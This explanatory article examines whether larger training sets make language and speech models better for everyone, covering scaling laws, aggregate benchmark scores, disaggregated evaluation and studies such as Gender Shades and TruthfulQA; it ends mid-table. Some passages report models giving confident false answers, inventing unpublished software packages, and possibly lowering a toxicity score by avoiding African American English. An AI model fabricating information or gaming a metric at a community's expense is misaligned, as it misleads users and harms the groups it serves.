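# Does more training data make AI work better for everyone? Benchmark averages, disagreement about quality, and disadvantaged groups

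## What do scaling laws and benchmark averages measure?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted curve, usually a power law, that relates a model's error to the amount of training data, the size of the model, or the computing power used in training. For language models, these curves have held over such a wide range that developers use them before a large training run to decide how big the model should be and how much text to collect. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a survey of more than 50 studies, found that these empirical fits do not always carry over from one type of model or training method to another.

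The error in such a curve is a single number, an average over a large body of test material. Diaz and Madaio (2023) argue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that a lower number does not necessarily mean better results for everyone who uses the model. Judging that argument requires knowing what goes into the average.

### Training, testing and loss

A language model learns from training data, a large collection of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each round an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Because a model might do well on its training text by memorising it, developers measure progress on test data, which is text they keep out of training.

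The usual measure is cross-entropy loss. For each token in the test text, the loss is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, without the minus sign. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.30, and 1 gives zero. The model's loss is the average over the whole test set, and lower is better. Some developers prefer perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

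The loss is already an average over tokens, even before we consider groups of people. If a test set contains a million tokens of newspaper prose and a thousand tokens of village gossip, the newspaper prose counts a thousand times as much.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. One of the best known, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), consists of exam-like questions in 57 academic subjects, and its main score is an average accuracy. This is an aggregate score, meaning one number for all the items, or all the people, in the test. Higher scores are better on most benchmarks, but lower values are better for loss and other measures of error.

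### The power law

The basic formula for the effect of data is

E = a × D^(−b) + c

where E is the error on the test set and D is the amount of training data. The constant a sets the height of the curve, b sets how quickly the error falls, and c is a floor that no further data of the same kind will remove. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, fitted curves of this shape to translation models of fixed size. Across translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition they found values of b between about 0.07 and 0.35, well below the 0.5 or 1 that most earlier theory had predicted. The floor has more than one source. A model of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity, and some error would remain even for a perfect model, because the words so far do not fully determine the next one.

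To illustrate the diminishing returns with invented numbers, let D be measured in millions of examples and E in per cent, with a = 40, b = 0.3 and c = 5.

| Training examples | Error (rounded) | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 45% | |
| 10 million | 25% | 20 points |
| 100 million | 15% | 10 points |
| 1 billion | 10% | 5 points |

Each tenfold increase in data halves the error above the floor. The first 20 points of improvement take 9 million extra examples, and the last 5 take 900 million.

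Real curves for language models are flatter still. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens and estimated b at about 0.095, using a version of the formula without a floor. At that rate, doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6 per cent, and increasing it tenfold lowers the loss by about 20 per cent. They saw no sign of flattening at the upper end, but expected the curve to flatten before the loss reached zero. A curve of this kind is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, so it is easy to extend beyond the last measurement.

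### How the curves became a reason to collect data

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but the training set only 1.8 times larger. Many of the large models that followed were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so that with ten times the computing power, each should be a little over three times larger. They tested the prediction with a model called Chinchilla, which used the same computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0. They called for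 "an increased focus on dataset scaling" and added, more speculatively, that larger datasets help only if the data is of high quality.

The sheer volume of training data is now one source of progress among several. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. The newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computing power, and the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, so much of the gain came from what was in the data, through wider scraping and better selection. Other gains come after this first stage of training, called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model produces answers and training makes those that earn a high score more likely. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*,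 cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models with downloadable parameters, capability at a given perplexity has risen about half as fast as the capability of the best such models.

Developers still take loss seriously. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes it as a common measure for comparing companies' models and publishes OpenAI's own figures as a start. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), those figures cover 13 models, and loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so the figures show only that successive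 models predict OpenAI's code better. Lorica notes that falling loss has gone along with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, which is a good reason to care about it, but none of these advances shows how well a model serves a speaker of Nigerian English.

### An aggregate is a weighted average of groups

Researchers typically measure scaling laws on aggregate test sets, which average over quite different subpopulations (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*). The average is the sum of each group's score multiplied by that group's share of the test.

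Suppose a test draws 90 per cent of its items from one group and 10 per cent from another, and a developer replaces a model with one trained on more data.

| | Share of the test | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 90% | 80 | 86 | +6 |
| Smaller group | 10% | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Aggregate score | 100% | 79 | 84 | +5 |

The old aggregate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 79, and the new one is 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 66 = 84. The aggregate rises by five points while the smaller group's score falls by four. With a six-point gain for the larger group, the aggregate would rise as long as the smaller group's score fell by less than 54 points. Weighting the groups equally would not fully solve the problem, because the plain average of their scores also rises, from 75 to 76.

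Two different things have happened to the smaller group in this example. Its own results got worse, which is an absolute decline. It also fell further behind the larger group, from 10 points to 20, which is a widening gap. These often come up together in discussion, but a gap can widen while everyone improves, and Hoffmann and colleagues happened to record such a case. They gave Gopher and Chinchilla a test called Winogender, in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. Overall accuracy rose from 71.4 to 78.3 per cent. For male pronouns it went from 68.0 to 71.2, for female pronouns from 71.3 to 79.6, and for neutral pronouns from 75.0 to 84.2. Every category gained, yet the distance between the lowest and the highest went from 7 points to 13. (The groups here are sets of test sentences, and it was the male pronouns that lagged.)

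In practice, too, an average can rise while performance on some of its parts falls. On MMLU, Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, tied in two, and did worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher as well as trained on more data, so the extra data may not have caused the lower scores. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) provides a cleaner but small example by tracking the loss on separate kinds of text during training. In one configuration, the loss on the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence, fell until the model had processed about half a billion tokens and then began to rise, while the loss on computer code from GitHub kept falling. This example compares kinds of text rather than groups of people, but it shows that the smooth curve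 for a whole test set need not describe each of its parts.

### Groups, communities and what the score stands for

Here, a group is a set of people or texts that an evaluator picks out. The texts by Nigerian writers in the International Corpus of English, a collection of samples from different countries, are one example. A community is a set of people who share a way of speaking, a culture or values, whether or not any dataset has a label for them. People who rely on radio for information and write little online can form a community, and Diaz and Madaio list them among the people a large web scrape may miss entirely. An evaluator can compute scores only for groups. It is a matter of judgement whether a group corresponds to a community that anyone would recognise as their own, and people belong to several communities at once and move between them.

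Many of the examples involve language. The standard variety of a language is the form that schools and institutions favour, and a dialect is any other form. African American English is a dialect with its own regular grammar. In it, "she be working" means that she works habitually, not that she is working now. A model that treats "she be working" as a faulty version of "she is working" has misread it.

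There is also a gap between the score and what people wanted to know. Diaz and Madaio describe it with two terms from measurement theory. The construct is the quality of interest, which nobody can observe directly, and the metric is the number that stands in for it. Their example is a tool that suggests the next words as someone types. The construct is how useful the tool is for the writing task, and possible metrics include the time taken to finish the text, the number of edits, and the number of suggestions accepted. These measures can give conflicting results. A writer who accepts many bland suggestions may finish sooner with a text that she likes less, and a tool that helps with a scientific report may be a nuisance in a message to a friend.

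A metric mismatch occurs when a metric rises without tracking what a community counts as good. Absolute decline and a widening gap are different because they concern only how scores are distributed, on the assumption that the score is the right one. In the 90/10 example, scoring each group separately was enough to find the smaller group's loss, but it would not reveal a scoring rule that was itself wrong for one of the groups.

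### The test set usually stays the same

When researchers draw a scaling curve, they enlarge the training set and usually keep the test set the same. Hestness and colleagues specified that they evaluated every model on the same validation set, however much data it had trained on. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens of their collection for testing and trained on subsets of the rest.

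A fixed test set keeps each group's weight constant, so any change in the average comes from the models. Among an app's users, the weights can shift. If the users split 90 to 10 between the two groups above, with scores of 86 and 66, the average is 84. If the smaller group then grows to 30 per cent of users, the average falls to 0.7 × 86 + 0.3 × 66 = 80, although nobody's results have changed.

Diaz and Madaio recognise that benchmarks use a fixed sample. They observe that in deployed systems the sample grows with the number of users, and their argument relies on evaluations that include more and more people. The argument therefore applies most directly to products in use. It applies less directly to the published scaling curves, because enlarging the training set does not add people to the test.

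The choice of test set also determines whose text counts toward the score. Kaplan and colleagues used a test set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a minimum number of upvotes. They also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web, and the loss on these fell almost in parallel as the models grew. This is evidence that one curve can represent several kinds of text. But they grouped the text by source, not by author, so the loss on a dialect that is rare in all of these sources could have followed a different trend without visibly affecting the curves. A community with no text in the test set has zero weight, so its results could get much better or much worse without changing the score.

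## Why might a larger dataset serve some communities worse?

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that even a very large dataset would not include everyone, because people missing from a small crawl of the web tend to be missing from a large one for the same reasons. Diaz and Madaio argued that even when a community does appear in the data, its members may have their own idea of what makes a model good, in which case a rising score is weak evidence that the model is improving for them.

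### Size and diversity

Bender and colleagues traced how text gets from a writer to a training set and found that every stage leaves some people out. Young people and people in rich countries write a disproportionate share of online text. Crawlers then collect more from some sites than from others. OpenAI gathered the training text for its GPT-2 model by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, only 8.8 to 15 per cent were women or girls. Some older people prefer to write about age discrimination on their own blogs, which crawlers are less likely to find because few sites link to them. Finally, developers filter the collected text. One well-known dataset excluded every page that contained any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which also affected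 sites built by and for LGBTQ people.

Kaplan and colleagues took both their training data and their test set from Reddit links, so a community with little text in the training data probably had little effect on the test score.

This is a good argument about shares, but it does not show that a bigger crawl makes a model worse for people whose share is small. If a community writes 1 per cent of a collection of 10 billion words and 0.5 per cent of a later collection of 100 billion, its share halves while its text grows from 100 million words to 500 million. Whether the model then handles that community's language better depends on whether the amount or the share matters more, which Bender and colleagues did not measure.

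### From a better score to a better model

Diaz and Madaio posted their paper in 2023 and published the final version in October 2024, in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. The paper is an argument about what one can infer from a scaling curve, and it contains no new experiments. A little notation makes the inference easier to follow.

Let D be a training dataset and π(D) the model that results from training on it. Let 𝒰 be the population the model is meant to serve, and U a sample of data from that population, such as a test set. There are then two quantities to keep apart:

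- μ*(𝒰, π(D)) is the construct, meaning the true quality of the model for the population.
- μ(U, π(D)) is the score that some metric gives the model on the sample.

When a developer moves from a dataset D₁ to a larger one, D₂, a scaling study can show that

μ(U, π(D₁)) < μ(U, π(D₂)),

taking higher scores as better. The conclusion people usually want is

μ*(𝒰, π(D₁)) < μ*(𝒰, π(D₂)).

A higher benchmark score shows that a model works better for a population only if the sample resembles that population and the metric tracks the quality that people care about. Even predicting one metric from another, which should be much easier, often fails. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data on how well results from smaller models predict performance on particular tasks, and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases.

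The notation also contains an assumption that Diaz and Madaio reject, which is that one μ* exists for the whole population. Their argument against it has four premises, the last of which they draw from the other three:

1. A metric reflects the people whose data went into the evaluation.
2. The number of sub-groups in an evaluation dataset grows with the size of the dataset.
3. Sub-groups can have incompatible values, and so need incompatible metrics.
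4. The risk of such incompatibility therefore grows with the size of the dataset.

They conclude that scaling laws for models that serve people are "at best, incomplete, and may be fundamentally flawed".

Much research on fairness concerns unequal scores on a single metric. Speech recognisers, for example, make more errors for speakers of African American English than for other speakers, but everyone involved can agree on what a correct transcript looks like. Diaz and Madaio focus more on communities that need different metrics. They cite research on India, where caste and religion are central to unfair treatment by algorithms, while popular measures of fairness grew out of American anti-discrimination law. A developer who computed the American measures separately for every Indian state would have more numbers but might still learn nothing about unfair treatment based on caste.

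### Testing the premises

The premise that metrics reflect who was sampled is the safest of the four. Bender and colleagues' figures support it, as does the social media research that Diaz and Madaio cite. For instance, one survey found that fewer than 20 per cent of Americans used Twitter, yet researchers often used Twitter data to draw conclusions about society in general.

If a developer samples people at random, the number of sub-groups in the dataset grows with its size, then levels off once the sample contains nearly all of them. For a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population, the chance that at least one member appears among n people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for 100 people, 63 per cent for 1,000 and over 99.99 per cent for 10,000. But a web crawl is not a random sample. If members of a group never write online, crawling more pages will not add them.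 Diaz and Madaio accept that convenient ways of collecting data turn up new groups more slowly.

They have a better case with products. The first users of an app come from a narrow set of groups and later users from a wider one, which they write as

supp(θ₀) ⊆ supp(θ₁) ⊆ … ⊆ 𝒰,

where supp(θ) is the set of people who could turn up in the sample at a given stage. Social media spread within and between countries in roughly this way.

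So far, "dataset size" has meant three things: the amount of training data, the amount of test data and the number of users. Diaz and Madaio link them by assuming that developers ideally draw training and test data from the same pool (in an 80/20 split, say), so that both grow together, and that in a product both grow with the number of users. But published scaling curves keep the test set fixed, and Diaz and Madaio recommend that future curves take its size into account. A company that trains on ten times as much text but keeps the same customers brings no new communities into its evaluation, whereas doubling its customers does, even if the model stays the same.

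The claim that communities can need incompatible metrics is plausible in principle. Diaz and Madaio cite surveys of differing values and a formal result by Skalse and Abate, who showed that merging several objectives into one number works only in a limited set of situations. But it is unclear how often the conflict arises in practice, since two communities that disagree about marriage may want the same thing from a tool that translates bus timetables.

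The chance that at least two groups need incompatible metrics grows with the number of groups. Suppose each pair has a 5 per cent chance of such a conflict, independently of the other pairs. With k groups there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance of at least one conflict is 5 per cent with two groups, 40 per cent with five and 90 per cent with ten. On these assumptions, a company that expands to ten countries should expect a conflict somewhere, but the chance for any particular pair is still 5 per cent. A larger evaluation also only helps the developer notice disagreements that existed before anyone sampled the groups.

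So adding communities to a sample does not by itself make the model worse for any of them. Diaz and Madaio's main explanation for how harm could arise is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. A developer who optimises hard for one metric may eventually damage qualities that the metric leaves out, including qualities that only some communities value. This can happen, but it depends on how hard developers optimise and on what the metric omits. It could also happen with a small dataset.

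Diaz and Madaio also make a technical mistake when they write that performance improves "superlinearly" with the size of the training set. That would mean each new example improves performance more than the last, whereas a power law for error implies diminishing returns. Correcting this does not undermine the argument and may even strengthen it. If a small group's results follow their own similar curve, a million more examples of that group's speech would help it a great deal, while a million more from a well-represented group would hardly change that group's results.

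### The comparison with multilingual models

When a model of limited capacity is trained on more languages, its performance on each can fall, and the drop tends to be largest for languages with little data. Diaz and Madaio open their paper with this problem, known as the "curse of multilinguality", and suggest that communities' values might compete in a similar way.

The comparison with multilingual models is suggestive, but it depends on the model having limited capacity, and developers usually enlarge the model along with the data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. It also fits Diaz and Madaio's main point awkwardly, because scores in the multilingual research fell on a metric that speakers of every language could accept, whereas Diaz and Madaio are mainly concerned with communities that would not accept the metric. They also note that the known remedies for multilingual models require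 a list of languages and a metric for each, and no such list exists for communities. This would make competition between values harder to fix, and it also makes it harder to establish that such competition is happening.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Diaz and Madaio's notation extends to single groups. Here μ_g is the model's score on data from group g, μ_h is its score on data from a better-served group h, and μ*_g is its quality by g's own standards. In this notation, the three problems from the previous section look like this as the training set grows.

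| Claim | In symbols | What would bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute decline | μ_g falls | Other people's data interferes with what the model learns about g |
| Widening gap | μ_h − μ_g grows | New data helps h more than it helps g |
| Metric mismatch | μ rises but μ*_g does not | The metric leaves out something that g values |

The four premises mostly support metric mismatch. If a metric reflects the standards of the people in the sample, the score can rise without the model getting better by other people's standards. As the number of users grows, it becomes more likely that some of them have different standards from the sample.

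Bender and colleagues offer more support for a widening gap. If each new crawl draws on the same well-represented writers, those writers may well gain most. But that is uncertain, because returns diminish and the best-served group has the least left to gain. None of the premises implies an absolute decline. That claim needs a separate mechanism, such as limited capacity, or direct evidence that results have got worse.

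### Were larger models less truthful, more toxic and more biased?

As direct evidence, Diaz and Madaio cite three studies, which found larger models to be less truthful, more toxic and more biased, respectively. These studies compared models of different sizes, not models with different amounts of training data, and the models date from about 2019 to 2021. None compared results for different communities of users. Diaz and Madaio also cite research on the LAION image datasets that did vary the amount of data.

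**Truthfulness.** Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They reasoned that a model which is better at predicting human text should also be better at reproducing human mistakes. Human judges rated the answers of four sizes of GPT-3:

| Parameters | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
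|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The share of true answers nearly halved, but "I have no comment" counts as true, and so do empty remarks, which the smaller models produced more often. Among informative answers, about a fifth were true at every model size. The largest model's informative answers were therefore hardly less accurate, but it gave far more of them. The share of all answers that were informative and false rose from 58.5 to 79.4 per cent, which makes the largest model worse for readers who believe what it writes.

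The choice of questions exaggerated the trend somewhat, because the researchers selected just over half of them after discarding candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. On the other questions, the average truth score still fell from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.284 for the largest.

Later models partly reversed the pattern. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report that on a multiple-choice version of the test, scores rose again at the largest sizes for models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic's model showed this rise only after developers had trained it to behave as though it had been told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that training, its larger versions still scored worse than its smaller ones.

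Researchers then looked for more cases of inverse scaling, in which performance on a task falls as models grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest for such tasks and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions. No submission met their criteria for either of the two higher prize levels. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times as much compute, and only four still showed inverse scaling.

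Some inverse scaling has persisted. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that on 115 of 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with 70 billion or more, by 66 per cent to 42 per cent on average. In other cases, scale helps very little. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests whether models invent code for things that cannot exist. For theoretical impossibilities, the rate of invention fell from 84 per cent in the smallest group of models to 32 per cent in the largest. But the largest models still made something up 85 per cent of the time when asked about certain plausibly named software packages that nobody had ever published.

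*Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) is the study that comes closest to Diaz and Madaio's actual claim, though they do not cite it in this connection. It tracked eight models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, as each was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. On five of twelve tasks, including both multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, accuracy clearly fell as training went on, and it fell faster in the larger models.

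This shows that more training text can make a model of fixed size worse at some tasks, but it is far from showing that more text makes a model worse for some groups of people. Michaelov and Bergen chose the tasks because larger models already did badly on them, and the models had not been further trained to follow instructions. The additional text also came from the same collection, so it did not bring in new communities.

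One of the contest tasks, Resisting Correction, is relevant to dialect. The model must repeat a sentence exactly, including any misspelling or unusual grammar. McKenzie and colleagues found that small models usually copied the oddity while larger ones more often corrected it, perhaps because they assigned standard sentences a higher probability. Michaelov and Bergen's models mostly improved on this task with more training, but the largest began to get worse. The same kind of error could change "she be working" in African American English to "she is working", although neither study tested dialect.

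*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) compared the toxicity of GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Before any adjustment, the largest model had the highest average toxicity score, which is the finding that Diaz and Madaio cite. Solaiman and Dennison then trained the models a little further on 80 carefully written answers to questions. After that, the largest model had the lowest toxicity score, and its other abilities stayed within 1 per cent of their earlier level on most tests.

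*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) contains a similar result about the content of training data. Adding text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, made the raw model more toxic. But after the researchers steered the models away from toxic language, the models trained on a higher proportion of 4chan text produced less toxic language, up to a certain proportion.

Neither result shows whether the corrected models suit everyone. Solaiman and Dennison chose the target values themselves and say these reflect an American point of view. They also warn that their automated toxicity scorer is more likely to flag African American English. A model could therefore improve its score partly by avoiding the dialect, a metric mismatch that would disadvantage the people who speak it.

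The third study, Parrish and colleagues' *BBQ* (2021), is a set of 58,492 questions that test whether models fall back on social stereotypes when they answer. A question might mention a girl and a boy and ask which of them is bad at maths. If the text gives no clue, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Diaz and Madaio incorrectly describe *BBQ* as a test of detecting biased language.

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4 per cent in the weakest model to 77.8 per cent in the best. But among wrong answers to unanswerable questions, the share that were stereotyped also rose, from 56 per cent to 77 per cent. The total number of stereotyped answers may still have fallen. With hypothetical totals of 100 errors for the weakest model and 60 for the best, it would fall from 56 to about 46. But a larger share of the remaining errors fell on the people the stereotypes target, which the accuracy figure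 would not show.

Later research on bias is harder to summarise than the research on toxicity. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which uses Spanish and Catalan versions of the same test, again shows bias scores generally rising with model size. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) separates stereotypes that models express openly from associations that emerge indirectly. As parameters and training data increased, explicit bias almost vanished, falling to a score of 0.03 in a model with 405 billion parameters, while implicit bias grew to about 0.72. If that result holds generally, a developer who checks only for explicit bias would see steady improvement and miss the growth in implicit bias.

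The result may depend on how bias is measured, though. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) correlates bias with model size on five tests and three categories: gender, race and religion. When models had to compare groups directly, 9 of the 15 correlations were significant, and in all 9 larger models were more biased. When models judged groups in isolation, only one correlation was significant. Size was also a poor guide to the bias of individual models. When models were asked to answer at random on one of the tests, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a bias score of 58.8, and an open model with 120 billion had a score of 2.8. *StereoTales* (2026) finds that harmful stereotypes persist across current models and providers and vary with the language of the prompt.

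### How others have used the argument

In their survey of scaling research, Sengupta and colleagues present Diaz and Madaio's paper first among the criticisms of scaling laws, but they state its claim more strongly than the original does. They write that greater diversity in the data "often leads to performance degradation rather than improvement", and that scaling laws fail in diverse real-world applications. Diaz and Madaio wrote more cautiously that models "may not, in fact, continue to improve" for everyone. Their evidence for an absolute decline in performance, which the survey describes as common, is the comparison with multilingual models and a handful of studies, most of them about model size.

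Diaz and Madaio make proposals that would help settle the matter. They suggest more local designs. They also ask researchers to check whether a scaling curve still holds when a different community has collected or labelled the test data, and to let the people affected choose the performance measure on the curve's vertical axis.

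## How are gaps between groups measured?

To tell whether more training data has left a group worse off or further behind, an evaluator has to score that group separately. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation. Medicine has a similar practice: the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate results by race, gender and age in clinical trials. The idea is simple, but Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, show how many choices it involves and how much those choices affect the result. An evaluator has to:

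1. choose the groups, for example by dialect, region or skin type;
2. label each test item with the group it belongs to;
3. choose a metric, such as the share of answers that are wrong;
4. compute each group's score, with a margin of error;
5. compare the scores.

The procedure usually applies one metric to everyone, which is the assumption that Diaz and Madaio dispute.

### Gender Shades

Two studies, from 2018 and 2020, made the method well known. The systems they tested are now out of date, but later researchers still borrow from the studies' designs.

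*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4 per cent of one existing test set and 7.4 per cent of another, so the researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They grouped people by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and skin colour varies widely within each category. A dermatologist assigned every face to one of six skin types, which the researchers then merged into "lighter" and "darker".

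| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Scores by gender alone or by skin type alone would have understated the problem. Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the test set but accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the errors. Researchers call a group like this, defined by two or more attributes, intersectional.

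The portraits from the African parliaments tended to be lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked by repeating the comparison within South Africa, where the photographs were consistent and the members' skin types varied most. There, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women and nobody else. The South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and a program with a true error rate of 10 per cent could get all 27 right by luck. The contrast with darker-skinned men is more reliable because there were about 190 of them.

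According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up research found that the study had led the three companies to address the disparities.

### Speech recognition and word error rate

The standard metric for speech recognition is word error rate. An evaluator compares the program's transcript with a human one and counts the words the program substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). With N words in the human transcript,

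word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

If someone says "she be working late" and the program writes "she is working", it has made one substitution and one deletion in four words, an error rate of 50 per cent. Inserted words also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100 per cent.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues measured the word error rates of systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They cut interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans into short snippets and matched them by length and by the speaker's age and gender, which left 2,141 snippets from each group. The average word error rate was 35 per cent for black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate (27 and 15 per cent) and Apple's the least (45 and 23 per cent).

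The averages understate how often the systems' transcripts were unusable. If a transcript is unusable when more than half its words are wrong, 23 per cent of the black speakers' snippets had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6 per cent of the white speakers'.

To look for the cause, Koenecke and colleagues found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Error rates on these phrases were still about twice as high for black speakers, so the gap probably came more from pronunciation and rhythm than from grammar or vocabulary. The white speakers all lived in California and the black speakers in the eastern United States, so region could explain some of the gap. But errors rose with the number of African American English features in a snippet. The black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few of these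 features, and their median error rate was 20 per cent, close to the 18 per cent for white speakers in Sacramento.

The pattern has outlasted those systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine speech models on Fair-Speech, a collection in which Americans of seven ethnic groups read the same sentences aloud. Black speakers had the highest error rate with every model, although the best model's rate for them was down to 8.5 per cent. (People reading prompts are easier to transcribe than people chatting in an interview, so not all of that improvement is real.)

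Word error rate also counts all errors equally. On Indian-accented speech from another collection, about half the errors made by the model Whisper-large-v3 were insertions, and many of these came from loops in which it repeated a phrase. A user might find these repeated words much harder to correct than the same number of misspelt names.

### Comparing loss on different texts

Comparing a language model's average loss per token across groups can be misleading. The software that splits text into tokens may cut one group's writing into more pieces than another's, which changes the average. Suppose two sentences are each 40 bytes long (a byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an unaccented English letter takes one). The first has 8 tokens with an average loss of 3.0, for a total of 24. The second has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2.6, for a total of 26. The model predicts the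 second sentence better per token but worse overall.

Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text:

bits per byte = total loss / (0.693 × number of bytes)

Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts the loss into bits. The two sentences come to 0.87 and 0.94 bits per byte, which puts them in the right order. The measure works well for dialects of one language but is less reliable across scripts, because a Hindi character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

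Some texts are also harder to predict for reasons unrelated to how the model treats a group. Koenecke and colleagues ran their interview transcripts through GPT-2 and got a perplexity of 45 for the black speakers and 55 for the white speakers. The black speakers in the sample had used fewer different words, which makes text easier to predict and so lowers perplexity. When the researchers compared versions of the same sentence, the result reversed. "He a pastor", which is grammatical in African American English, had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor".

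Researchers can measure a gap across a whole test set by using parallel texts, which give the same content in two language varieties. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested nine models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on reasoning problems in standard American English and African American English. Every model had a higher loss on the African American English version. The average increase was about 0.56 per token, which means a perplexity about 75 per cent higher.

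Part of that gap may be unavoidable. Written dialect has no agreed spelling, so a writer might choose "talking", "talkin" or "talkin'", and even a perfect model could not reliably predict which. Accuracy on the problems is a better measure, because the correct answer is the same in both versions. Models were about 3.1 percentage points less accurate on the dialect version. Random typing errors and odd capitalisation in the standard version lowered their accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

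Parallel texts rarely exist already, so someone has to produce one side. One of Yang's collections starts with real tweets in African American English, which people rewrote in standard English. Another uses a program that converts standard sentences into five dialects by applying grammatical rules. The program can produce as much text as an evaluator needs, but it may combine features in ways no speaker would, and it leaves out the vocabulary and subjects found in real dialect. A text-similarity model also scored the program's pairs as closer in meaning (above 0.98, where 1 is identical) than the tweet pairs (0.92), so the program may change less than a real speaker would. A gap on synthetic dialect is good evidence that a model reacts to certain grammatical features, but weaker evidence of how well it serves the people who use them. Yang recommends collecting parallel texts from native speakers.

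### Absolute gap, ratio and worst group

Once each group has a score, researchers can measure the gap in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a developer trains a model on more data and both groups' error rates fall.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, group A | 10% | 4% |
| Error rate, group B | 20% | 10% |
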